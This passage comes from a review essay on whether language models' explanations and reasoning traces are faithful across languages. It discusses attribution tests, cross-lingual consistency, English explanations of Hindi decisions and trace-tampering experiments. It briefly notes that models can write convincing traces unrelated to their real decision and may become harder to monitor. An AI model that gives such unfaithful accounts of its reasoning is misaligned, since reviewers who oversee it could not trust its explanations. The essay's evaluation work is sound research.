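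The effect can be much larger in practice. On an English inference dataset, attention scores for Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 86.4 per cent under deletion, which suggests a faithful explanation, but 42.6 per cent under infill, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3 per cent under deletion to 91.8 per cent under infill. Most of the 28 English comparisons changed less, and only five crossed the 55 per cent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both figures and treating the gap as uncertainty.

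Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already noticed the problem in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They compared three attribution methods on an English sentiment task and could make any of them score best by changing how the test modified the text.

### Why ICE does not rank languages

Basu and Chakraborty also tested the seven models on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Win rates for attention ranged from 12.0 to 82.7 per cent. Both extremes are German, so the range does not run from languages with bad explanations to languages with good ones. The table gives win rates for four of the models, first under deletion and then under infill.

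| Model | French | German | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8 / 23.9 | 49.1 / 52.2 | 65.4 / 68.8 | 29.7 / 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 / 81.8 | 39.1 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 35.1 | 73.0 / 70.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 81.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 67.2 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 12.0 | 65.4 / no valid output | 49.0 / 50.7 |

French is the best of these languages for Llama and the worst for GPT-2. Hindi is the best for GPT-2 and the worst for Qwen.

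The datasets also differ. The French one contains film reviews and the German one customer feedback from social media, so a difference between the two languages could come from the kind of text. As a control, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 English film-review sentences into both languages.

| Model and text | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original datasets | 15.8% | 52.4% |
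| GPT-2, translated sentences | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, translated sentences | 36.3% | 41.4% |

GPT-2's win rate on German fell from 52.4 per cent on the original dataset to 34.1 per cent on the translated sentences. German scored far above French on the original datasets but slightly below it on the translated sentences. For Qwen, the translated sentences gave the opposite order. Differences of 3 to 5 points on 200 sentences are too small to rank the languages either way, but changing the text alone can move a win rate by about 20 points. A ranking of languages based on the original datasets would therefore partly reflect the difference between film reviews and customer feedback. Basu and Chakraborty say that their results depend on the combination of model, language, dataset and operator, and do not rank languages.

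Two further results support the same conclusion. Rewording the English prompt moved GPT-2's win rate on short reviews between 43.4 and 72.7 per cent, and nobody can say which Turkish prompt is equivalent to a given English one. GPT-2's win rate also varies within the paper, appearing as both 49.1 and 52.4 per cent on German and as both 15.8 and 49.0 per cent on French, apparently for the same share of tokens.

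Token splitting does not explain the pattern across languages. GPT-2 needs 8.1 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and only 1.8 times as many for French, but it did far better on Hindi than on French. This does not contradict Zhao and Aletras, who compared models within one language. The random baseline may also hide some of the effect of splitting, since random tokens from heavily split Hindi text are mostly meaningless fragments and should be easy to beat.

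### When the answers themselves differ

The consistency test assumes that the model gives the same answer in both languages, but often it doesn't. In *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, Xing, He and colleagues (2024) report that when GPT-3.5 was asked which team Lionel Messi played for, it answered Paris Saint-Germain, which they counted as correct, in English and Spanish, but Barcelona in Chinese and Japanese.

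Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a measure called RankC. For each question, a model ranks about ten candidate answers in each language. RankC compares the top candidate, then the top two, and so on:

consistency = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + w₃ × P@3 + …

P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common, and the score is the weighted sum of these values. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, and the weights add up to 1. With three candidates, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the English ranking is Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo and the Hungarian ranking is Shanghai, Beijing, Tokyo, then P@1 is 0, P@2 and P@3 are 1, and the score is 0.33. Two languages that give the same wrong answer count as consistent.

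BLOOM-3b's consistency averaged only 25 per cent across 17 languages. Making BLOOM five times as large improved accuracy but raised consistency by 2 points. Newer models do somewhat better. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 35 to 42 per cent for consistency on recalling facts and 58 to 67 per cent on multiple-choice questions. The most reliable training method, which directly rewards similar rankings in all the languages, raised the scores on recalling facts to about 55 per cent.

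The evidence on whether larger models are more consistent across languages is mixed. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) found that they are, especially in science subjects. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that larger models, including several with more than 20 billion parameters, were more accurate but still uneven across languages. On hard questions, even a fairly large model seldom gives the right answer in every language. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 383 obscure factual questions in 12 languages. It answered 9 correctly in all 12 languages, 202 in only some, and 172 in none.

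Much of this inconsistency is probably random. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One question was about the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, which only Hindi Wikipedia covers. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi. Its answers in other languages varied widely but centred on about the same year. For about 90 per cent of the questions from single-language Wikipedia articles, the averaged answers in two languages differed no more than correct answers with different wording do. Tests of explanation consistency should therefore compare the most common of several sampled answers, because a single run could make two languages seem to disagree when the model's answers only vary between runs.

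Removing the cases with different answers tends to leave easy ones that the model gets right in both languages, and explanations may agree more on these than on the rest. Accuracy also complicates the comparison of answers, because a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore separates pairs of answers into both right, one right and both wrong. The same division would work for explanations, with agreement reported separately for pairs where both answers are right and pairs where both are wrong.

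Sometimes a model's answers ought to differ across languages. Qi, Wang and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, where one would expect "yes" in English and "no" in Japanese, so explanations that agreed across the two languages would be suspicious.

### What a disagreement can mean

When a model gives the same answer in two languages but the explanations disagree, Zaman and Belinkov's approach counts this against the attribution method. Ju and colleagues object that the model's reasoning may have changed, in which case a faithful method should give different scores. Matching answers do not rule this out, because with two possible labels, a model that reasoned at random would still give the same answer half the time. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written reasoning, where the same final answer can come with different supporting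 claims.

The objection is especially strong for translations, because a translation replaces every word, whereas Ju and colleagues considered English sentences with a few words replaced. A model trained on little Spanish might respond to "desagradable" but not to a subtler complaint that it would respond to in English.

Translation can also change which words an explanation can include. If "not great" becomes "malo" (bad), the review is still negative, but no Spanish word corresponds to "not". Comparing explanations for two independent Spanish translations of the same review can help measure this effect. If they differ from each other as much as they differ from the English explanation, the disagreement mostly reflects sensitivity to wording rather than to the change of language.

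A researcher could test each explanation in both languages to find out whether the model or the attribution method is responsible for a disagreement. Suppose the method ranks "dead" first in the English version of the earlier battery review but "verweigerte" first in the German. The researcher removes each word and its translation in turn and measures how far the probability of "negative" falls. These invented results show two possibilities.

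| Words removed | Fall in English | Fall in German if the model uses different cues | Fall in German if the German explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| dead / tot | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| refused / verweigerte | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

In the third column, each explanation highlights the word that matters in its own language, so the disagreement is real and a German speaker should be told about "verweigerte". In the last column, "tot" matters most in German too, but the attribution method missed it. The same experiment would show that the activation scores are unreliable, because words with long vectors would often not matter in either language.

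Real results would be harder to interpret. ICE shows that deletion and infill can lead to opposite conclusions, so the researcher should use both and include random words for comparison. The difference between a fall of 0.40 in English and 0.30 in German may also reflect the model's initial confidence, so it is safer to compare how the words rank within each language than to compare the size of the falls between languages.

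## Whether an English explanation reflects a decision made in another language

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) give the example of an Indian bank customer who writes in Hindi that money has left her account but has not arrived. The support team reads English, so the bank's language model explains the message to them in English. They report that the model sometimes summarises such a message as a failed transaction. The team might then look for a payment that never went through instead of a missing credit, and nobody who reads only English could spot the mistake.

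### Three combinations of languages

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the language of an explanation affects its faithfulness. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B three tasks: natural language inference (e-SNLI), checking a claim against a passage (FEVER) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The models worked under three conditions:

- English text with an English explanation
- Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali text with an explanation in the same language
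- the same non-English text with an English explanation

In every condition, the model gave a label, copied one to three pieces of evidence word for word from the text, and wrote a short explanation. The evidence stayed in the language of the text even when the explanation was in English, so the researchers could test it by masking words in the input:

comprehensiveness = share of texts whose label changes when the cited words are masked

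sufficiency = share of texts whose label stays the same when all the other words are masked

These versions of the two measures count labels, while those of DeYoung and colleagues subtract probabilities. Higher scores are better on both measures here. A third measure, scored from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the model's evidence and evidence marked by people. It is a proxy for plausibility and correlated fairly well (0.67) with bilingual raters' judgements of how convincing the explanations were.

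The table shows Qwen's results on natural language inference, first with explanations in the language of the text and then with English ones.

| Language of the text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Arabic | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.500 → 0.538 |
| Bengali | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.375 → 0.507 |
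| Chinese | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.597 → 0.516 |

Asking for explanations in English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. The largest relative fall was for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101. Accuracy changed by less than 0.01 in every combination, so the models apparently processed the texts equally well in both conditions.

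Agreement with human evidence rose in 16 of the 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which English explanations come with evidence that looks better to people but has less effect on the model's decision. The exceptions don't follow a clear pattern by language. On natural language inference, agreement for Chinese fell with Qwen but rose from 0.129 to 0.379 with Llama, while agreement for Hindi rose with Qwen and fell with Llama.

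On hate speech, agreement rose in four combinations and fell in four. In one Chinese example, the model's Chinese explanation cited a slur, and masking the slur and the insult after it changed the label. Its English explanation left out the slur and cited the more general hostility in the rest of the sentence, but masking those words did not change the label.

### Why asking for English could change the evidence

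The models wrote their evidence before their English explanation, so the explanation couldn't affect the evidence. But the instruction to explain in English was already in the prompt, so it could have affected everything the models wrote, including their choice of evidence.

To check whether the order mattered, Banerjee and colleagues had the models write the explanation first and the evidence second. Comprehensiveness changed by at most 0.008 in any comparison. The two orders also produced mostly the same evidence, with an average overlap reported as 0.78 in the main text and 0.87 in the appendix. Writing the English sentences first made little further difference, which fits the idea that the instruction itself is responsible. The test doesn't show how the instruction has this effect. The instruction may strengthen the English default that other researchers have found inside such models,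 but Banerjee and colleagues did not examine internal states.

### Doubts about the measurement

Machine translation is unlikely to explain the result, because the models received the same translated texts in both non-English conditions. However, the use of translated texts does limit how far the result applies. In an audit of 50 texts per language, bilingual annotators found that the translation fully preserved the meaning of 86 per cent of the Bengali texts and 92 per cent of the Chinese ones. But even an accurate translation of an American insult is not what a Hindi speaker would write. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, argues for using texts originally written in each language, because translated benchmarks carry over the assumptions of the source language.

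The masking is a more serious problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that nearly all masked film reviews were abnormal input for an instruction-following decoder, and Basu and Chakraborty avoided masking decoders because doing so produces degenerate outputs. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that unnatural input can make a model refuse to answer. The absolute scores also look odd. On fact-checking, Qwen's comprehensiveness was 0.931 for Chinese explanations of Chinese texts but 0.271 for English explanations of English texts. Qwen's evidence is unlikely to be more than three times as faithful in Chinese, so only comparisons within one language seem safe.

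Even those comparisons have another possible explanation. Asking for an English explanation might make a model less likely to change its label, whichever words are masked. Masking the evidence would then change fewer labels, which lowers comprehensiveness, and masking everything else would also change fewer labels, which raises sufficiency. All 24 combinations show this pattern, and it could appear even if the model cited the same words in both conditions. It would arise if the researchers recomputed each label with the prompt that had produced the explanation, which seems the natural way to run the test.

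The models did cite different words to some extent, because their agreement with human evidence changed and that measure doesn't involve masking. Testing both sets of evidence with the same prompt, or masking an equal number of random words under each prompt for comparison, could show whether the new evidence is less faithful. Banerjee and colleagues report neither control.

Even if the effect is real, they may describe it too harshly. They interpret low comprehensiveness with high sufficiency as a sign that the model is justifying its decision after the fact. In the earlier battery review, citing "dead" alone produced the same combination because the explanation left out a second real reason. Their Hindi example is similar. The text says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella. Qwen cited both facts in its Hindi explanation but only the rain in its English one. The English explanation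 is incomplete, but the rain may still have been one of Qwen's reasons.

None of these tests examines the English sentences. The bank's model could cite the right Hindi words and still tell the support team that the transaction had failed.

### A test that doesn't need masking

Both models are small, and larger ones may explain themselves better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it:

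gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, the gain is 0.25, because it corrected a quarter of the errors. Gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

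This is encouraging for written explanations in general, but it doesn't show that they remain accurate when written in a different language from the decision. The same test could compare Hindi and English explanations of the same Hindi decisions by checking which ones lead to better predictions of the model's answers to other Hindi messages. It would test the English sentences directly and use only natural text. The predicting models would have to read Hindi about as well as English, or the English explanations would have an unfair advantage.

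### Models' own justifications in other languages

An earlier study, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), asked models to quote their evidence for judging film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, with prompts in the language of the review. Chance-corrected agreement with the evidence people selected was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but Mistral-7B scored only 0.32 in Danish and 0.31 in Italian. Its verdicts in those languages were nearly as accurate as in English, so correct answers don't guarantee that a model will quote the evidence people would.

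Brandl and Eberle also masked the quoted words in English reviews and news articles. Masking the models' evidence affected their predictions at least as much as masking evidence chosen by people, especially for the first words masked. Both sets of words had the largest effect when the researchers masked the most influential ones first, and the effect of the models' evidence was weaker when they masked words in random order. They report no such test in Danish or Italian.

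*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) used hate speech originally posted in Hindi. One post translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." Native speakers marked three offensive expressions in the Hindi, including the ones translated as "feels offended" and "bark". Three language models found only "dogs". A reviewer reading only the English could easily miss "feels offended" too, because the translation looks harmless.

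Models' evidence is sometimes closer to human judgement in Hindi than in English. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1's agreement with native speakers was 0.43 in Hindi and 0.40 in English, while GPT-4o's was 0.39 in Hindi and 0.46 in English. Only 52 per cent of Llama's Hindi verdicts were right, so its evidence can resemble a person's even when its decisions are poor.

A model's English output may not be the most faithful to its internal state either. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) checked what models wrote against their internal beliefs about whether maths problems were solvable. Gemma and Qwen were more faithful in under-represented languages than in English, while Llama 3.1 8B was most faithful in English.

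A counterfactual explanation shows how a text would have to change to get a different decision. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three models write such explanations for mBERT's decisions in five languages other than English. The models either edited the text directly or edited an English version and translated the result. On German topic classification, Qwen2.5-7B's direct edits changed mBERT's decision 77 per cent of the time, and its edits through English changed it 94 per cent of the time. But the texts edited through English were on average 15 per cent less similar to the originals, partly because translation rewords everything. When more of the text changes, the user learns less about which part affected the decision.

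### Auditing in Hindi and reporting in English

Banerjee and colleagues recommend auditing explanations in the language of the input and treating English explanations as summaries. The evidence that English makes explanations less faithful is weaker than they suggest, but the recommendation is still sensible, because only someone who reads Hindi can tell whether a quoted insult is offensive or whether "failed" is a fair summary of the customer's message.

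The case for English reports is mainly practical. A company that supports 30 languages can't have a reviewer for each one on every team, and a reviewer who can't read the explanation provides no oversight. Using English can also improve the decisions. According to *ALARB* (2025), Gemma-3-12B's share of fully correct verdicts on Arabic legal cases rose by 9.4 percentage points, to 39 per cent, when it reasoned in English about partly translated cases.

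Translating the message into English and asking the model to decide again is an unreliable way to explain the original decision, because the second decision may differ. In an example from *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a model accepted an excuse in English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian but rejected it in Arabic. An explanation of the English verdict would not help an Arabic speaker understand why the model rejected her excuse.

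The two approaches can work together if the bank separates the decision from the report:

1. The model labels the Hindi message and quotes its evidence, using a prompt that doesn't mention English. The bank stores both.
2. In a second step, the model translates the quoted evidence and writes an English summary. It can't change the stored label or evidence.
3. A separate check compares the summary with the original message, looking for lost distinctions such as "debited but not received".
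4. Hindi readers audit a sample of cases, and all cases that depend on slang or insults. They also test whether the quoted evidence affects the label, using deletion and replacement as well as random words for comparison.

The second step prevents the request for English from influencing the choice of evidence, but it requires running the model again. The third step is necessary because the second doesn't guarantee a good summary. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise recommend a verification step when a language model puts the results of other explanation methods into words.

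The reviewer should see the original evidence and its translation above the summary. Participants in a user study that Sun describes overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI system's advice was correct. Those who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations more. If the English summary came first, the reviewers most inclined to trust the model might never look at the customer's own words.

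## Whether reasoning traces are equally faithful in every language

The reasoning a model writes before it answers looks like a ready-made explanation, but a model can write a convincing trace for an answthat never depended on it. Most tests of this have been in English, so it is unclear whether a trace in Swahili or Yoruba is a better or worse guide to the model's decision than an English one. If the bank's Hindi-speaking auditors could trust the model's trace, they would have much less need for quoted evidence and summaries.

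### Tampering with the trace

The usual test of faithfulness is to alter the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used four alterations adapted from tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in English.

| Test | What happens to the trace |
|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first third remains |
| Filler | A dot replaces every character |
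| Adding a mistake | A second model replaces one word with its opposite |
| Paraphrasing | A second model rewrites the first three quarters, and the original model writes the rest |

After each alteration, they put the model's original answer back at the end and measured how probable the model now found it. If z is the answer's probability after the original trace and z′ its probability after the altered one, then

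drop = ln z − ln z′

These invented cases show why they use logarithms.

| Probability before | Probability after | Simple difference | Logarithmic drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In both of the first two rows, the alteration makes the answer ten times less likely, so the logarithmic drop is the same. Because the simple difference cannot exceed the starting probability, it would understate the effect in languages where the model assigns its answers a lower probability before the alteration.

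A large drop means the answer relied on the text of the trace. If there is hardly any drop, the model could probably have reached the answer without it.

Paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Lanham and colleagues meant the paraphrase to keep the meaning, so a changed answer counted against faithfulness because it suggested that the model depended on the wording and not on the stated reasons. In the newer study, by Resck and colleagues, the paraphrases altered the traces so much that they changed 16 per cent of answers, twice as many as the one-word mistakes did. The study therefore treats paraphrasing as another way of corrupting the trace, and counts a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness.

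### Getting a trace in the user's language

Testing whether a Yoruba reasoning trace is faithful requires a model that writes its trace in Yoruba. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get eight open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to reason in the language of the question. They either instructed the model to use that language or wrote the first sentence of the trace in it. Six of the models, labelled R1, are Qwen and Llama models that learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

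Asking the models to reason in another language often failed, and they typically reasoned in English instead. Writing the first sentence of their reasoning in that language usually worked, but it could have serious drawbacks. The table gives results on multiple-choice questions for each method, in that order.

| Model | Language | Share of trace in that language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | Yoruba | 16% → 97% | 26% → 8% |
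| R1-Qwen-14B | Bengali | 2% → 94% | 56% → 34% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | French | 5% → 97% | 73% → 75% |
| R1-Llama-70B | Bengali | 1% → 91% | 51% → 62% |

Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and control over the language. In their largest model, however, accuracy rose in nine of the 15 languages and fell in four, so the trade-off may be partly a weakness of small models.

### Swapping traces between languages

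Zhao and colleagues then gave a model the trace it had written for the same problem in another language, and asked for an answer straight away. They used 250 school maths problems in 11 languages. When each problem came with its original trace, R1-Qwen-14B solved 87 per cent of the problems in Chinese and 38 per cent in Telugu. When the researchers swapped the Chinese and Telugu traces, it solved 40 per cent in Chinese and 87 per cent in Telugu.

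Accuracy therefore followed the trace much more than the question. This is good evidence that the model uses the trace, but it may just be copying the answer, which usually appears at the end of a complete trace.

The swap also suggests that the low-resource traces fail mainly because the reasoning is poor, not because of the language it is written in. If the model reasoned well in Swahili but had trouble reading the result, translating the trace into English should help a lot, but machine translation raised accuracy with Swahili traces by at most 3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues say that translation usually helped with Telugu traces too, but their figures for this model show a small loss in 10 of the 11 question languages.

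### Missing endings and wrong numbers

A more direct test of reliance is to remove the last third of each trace or change a number in its last sentence to a wrong one. The table shows how much of its original accuracy R1-Qwen-32B lost and how often it gave that wrong number as its answer.

| Language | Accuracy lost, last third removed | Accuracy lost, wrong number | Answers matching the wrong number |
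|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| German | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Japanese | 34% | 72% | 57% |
| Thai | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 43% | 73% | 60% |

The model mostly ignored the wrong number in English but copied it about half the time in the other languages here. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English. The wrong-number test clearly supports this for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, but not for every model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 87 per cent of its accuracy in English, about as much as in most other languages, and the largest Llama model was least affected by wrong numbers in Chinese.

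The two models from the newer Qwen3 family rarely copied the wrong number in any language. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the problems in training. But if the models had memorised the answers, they should also have stayed accurate when the last third of the trace was removed, and they lost 72 to 89 per cent of their accuracy. The wrong-number test leaves earlier sentences in that third unchanged, so perhaps the models took the right answer from one of them.

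Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on its reasoning trace when the model seldom answers correctly. In Telugu, removing the last third of the trace more than doubled R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy, from about 18 to 40 per cent. A test based on lost accuracy would score this as negative reliance, even though the ending clearly affected the answers. Resck and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the model's own answer, correct or not.

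### How early the answer is there

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined when a model first has the right answer. They cut the reasoning traces for the school maths problems after 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, and made the model answer at each point. With no trace, the largest model solved around a fifth of the problems on a single try in English, French and Chinese.

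A correct early answer is less interesting if the trace has already stated it. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate

latent reasoning score = average over all cuts of a × (1 − g)

where a is the accuracy at that cut and g is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible text. If the model solves half the problems at some cut, and the answer is already visible for a fifth of those, that cut contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

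The first two columns below are their results for R1-Qwen-32B. The last divides the second by the first.

| Language | Average accuracy over all cuts | Latent reasoning score | Score as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Thai | 0.69 | 0.46 | 67% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that unwritten reasoning is much weaker in low-resource languages and that the model depends more on a fully written trace in those languages. The last column makes the second conclusion doubtful. The model solves far fewer problems in Swahili than in English, but when it solves one from a partial trace, that trace is no more likely to contain the answer already.

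Some of the early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took problems that the model had solved without a trace and changed one number in each, intending to change the answer. In ten attempts at each problem, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer at least once for 27 to 47 per cent of the problems, depending on the language. These figures are somewhat too high because about a tenth of the edits did not change the answer. The model also solved 76 to 91 per cent of reworded versions without a trace, so it had not simply memorised the wording of the questions.

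Liu and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, and suggest that the models follow an English-centred pathway. Using the logit lens, they found that the right answer rose through the ranking at similar layers in every language. Internal states for well-resourced languages were also more similar to the English ones. This evidence is thin, because the answers are numbers, which look the same in all 11 languages, and similarity between states can be misleading for the reasons Holmström and colleagues give.

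On competition problems, the score was at most 0.06 in any language, so these models needed to write their reasoning down. That need may not last, since frontier models are solving more hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Right answers without the first step

A model that needs several pieces of information may not combine them in the order a person would write down. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) asked models questions that require two documents. One question was about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position as chief of protocol.

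The researchers also asked Gemma-3-27B each step as a separate question. Sometimes it answered the full question correctly but could not name the person in the first step. This happened in 16 per cent of correct answers to Chinese questions when both documents were also in Chinese, and in 33 per cent when the documents were in mixed languages. The figures for English questions were 7 and 12 per cent.

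The model still used the first document in these cases. When Meng and colleagues measured each document's contribution by deleting its words, the first accounted for at least a third of the total. The model seems able to use the information without being able to state it. Scoring could also explain part of the 33 per cent. The first answer is often a name, and with mixed documents the model more often replied to Chinese questions in the wrong language, so "Shirley Temple" in Latin letters might count as a failure.

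The opposite failure also occurred. In up to 18 per cent of wrong answers, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. That maximum was for all-Chinese material, and the highest figure for mixed languages was 11 per cent.

Meng and colleagues did not test written traces, and all five of their languages are well resourced. But their results give reason to doubt that the model always identifies the actress first, as a trace beginning "The actress was Shirley Temple" would imply.

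### The Reliance Hypothesis

School maths can't show what happens when a model could remember the answer. Resck and colleagues propose that a model relies more on its trace when it cannot recall the answer. A model may recall which religion a festival belongs to when asked in English, and so ignore a mistake in its reasoning. If it can't recall the fact in Yoruba, it has little except the trace to base its answer on. Calculations have to be worked out in every language. The model should therefore rely more on its trace in lower-resource languages for knowledge questions, but not for reasoning questions.

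They tested this with 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English and professional translations into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Of the eight subjects, four mainly require knowledge, including world religions and clinical knowledge, and the other four are formal logic and three kinds of mathematics. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya Expanse 8B.

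Resource level is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens in a large web collection, so an increase of 1 means ten times as much text. It ranges from 4.63 for Yoruba to 12.45 for English. The table shows how the average logarithmic drop changes with each increase of 1. A negative number means reliance is higher in languages with less text.

| Test | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
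|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Filler | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Adding a mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

English and Yoruba are 7.8 steps apart, so the slope of −0.16 predicts that the average drop after a one-word mistake will be about 1.3 larger in Yoruba than in English. The measured gap was 1.2, which is equivalent to making the original answer less than a third as likely.

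With only eight languages, such a slope could be a coincidence. Resck and colleagues reassigned the eight resource levels to the languages in all 40,320 possible ways and counted how often the slope was at least as extreme as the observed one. By this test, the knowledge slopes were significant for every alteration except early answering, and the difference between knowledge and reasoning was significant for three of the four alterations.

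The average was higher in Yoruba because more answers depended on the trace, not because each one depended on it more heavily. One wrong word changed the probability of 4 per cent of knowledge answers in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba, but these changes were not significantly larger in Yoruba. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 was just enough to count as a change, and most of the answers themselves stayed the same.

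Changed answers show the same contrast. Among knowledge questions with a usable answer in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

### Confidence and a Simpson's paradox

If missing knowledge is the cause, a model's confidence should help predict its reliance. For knowledge questions with an added mistake, the correlation between a language's average confidence (the log-probability of the answer) and its average drop was −0.97, but the average correlation within a single language was −0.01.

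Resck and colleagues call this a Simpson's paradox, a trend across groups that disappears or reverses within each group. An invented example with 100 answers per language shows how it can arise.

| | Confident answers | Average drop | Unsure answers | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Yoruba | 60 | 1.3 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Both together | 150 | 0.58 | 50 | 1.06 |

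Within each language, confidence makes no difference to whether an answer depends on its trace. It appears to matter when the languages are combined, but only because more of the low-confidence answers are in Yoruba. An auditor therefore could not find the Yoruba answers that depend on their traces by selecting those with the lowest confidence.

Resck and colleagues argue that a cause at the level of the language, such as a general lack of knowledge in Yoruba, should produce exactly this pattern. But their hypothesis concerns whether the model can recall a particular fact, and it surely recalls some facts in Yoruba and not others, so differences should also appear within the language. They don't, possibly because the researchers measured confidence after the model had written its trace, when the median probability of the answer was 1.00. Confidence at that point is a poor measure of what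 the model could have recalled beforehand. It would be better to ask each question without a trace first, as Liu and colleagues did for maths. If the hypothesis is right, the answers the model already gives without a trace should be the ones that stay the same when the trace contains a mistake.

Confidence also can't explain the contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions, because it falls at almost the same rate for both as a language's resource level drops.

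### The missing Yoruba answers

A response counted only if it contained both a trace and an answer in the required format. In English, 97 per cent of responses did, but in Yoruba only 35 per cent did. The excluded responses might have differed from those counted, which would bias the result in an unknown direction.

The losses were also uneven. In Yoruba, 69 per cent of Qwen's responses were usable but only 4 per cent of Aya's, which left about 54 Aya responses across eight subjects. The analysis gives each model equal weight within a subject, so these few responses count as much as Qwen's roughly 900. Aya also shows the largest contrast between knowledge and reasoning, and Qwen shows the smallest.

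Resck and colleagues repeated the one-word test on stricter selections of the data.

| Data included | Slope for knowledge questions | Difference from reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 | −0.10 |
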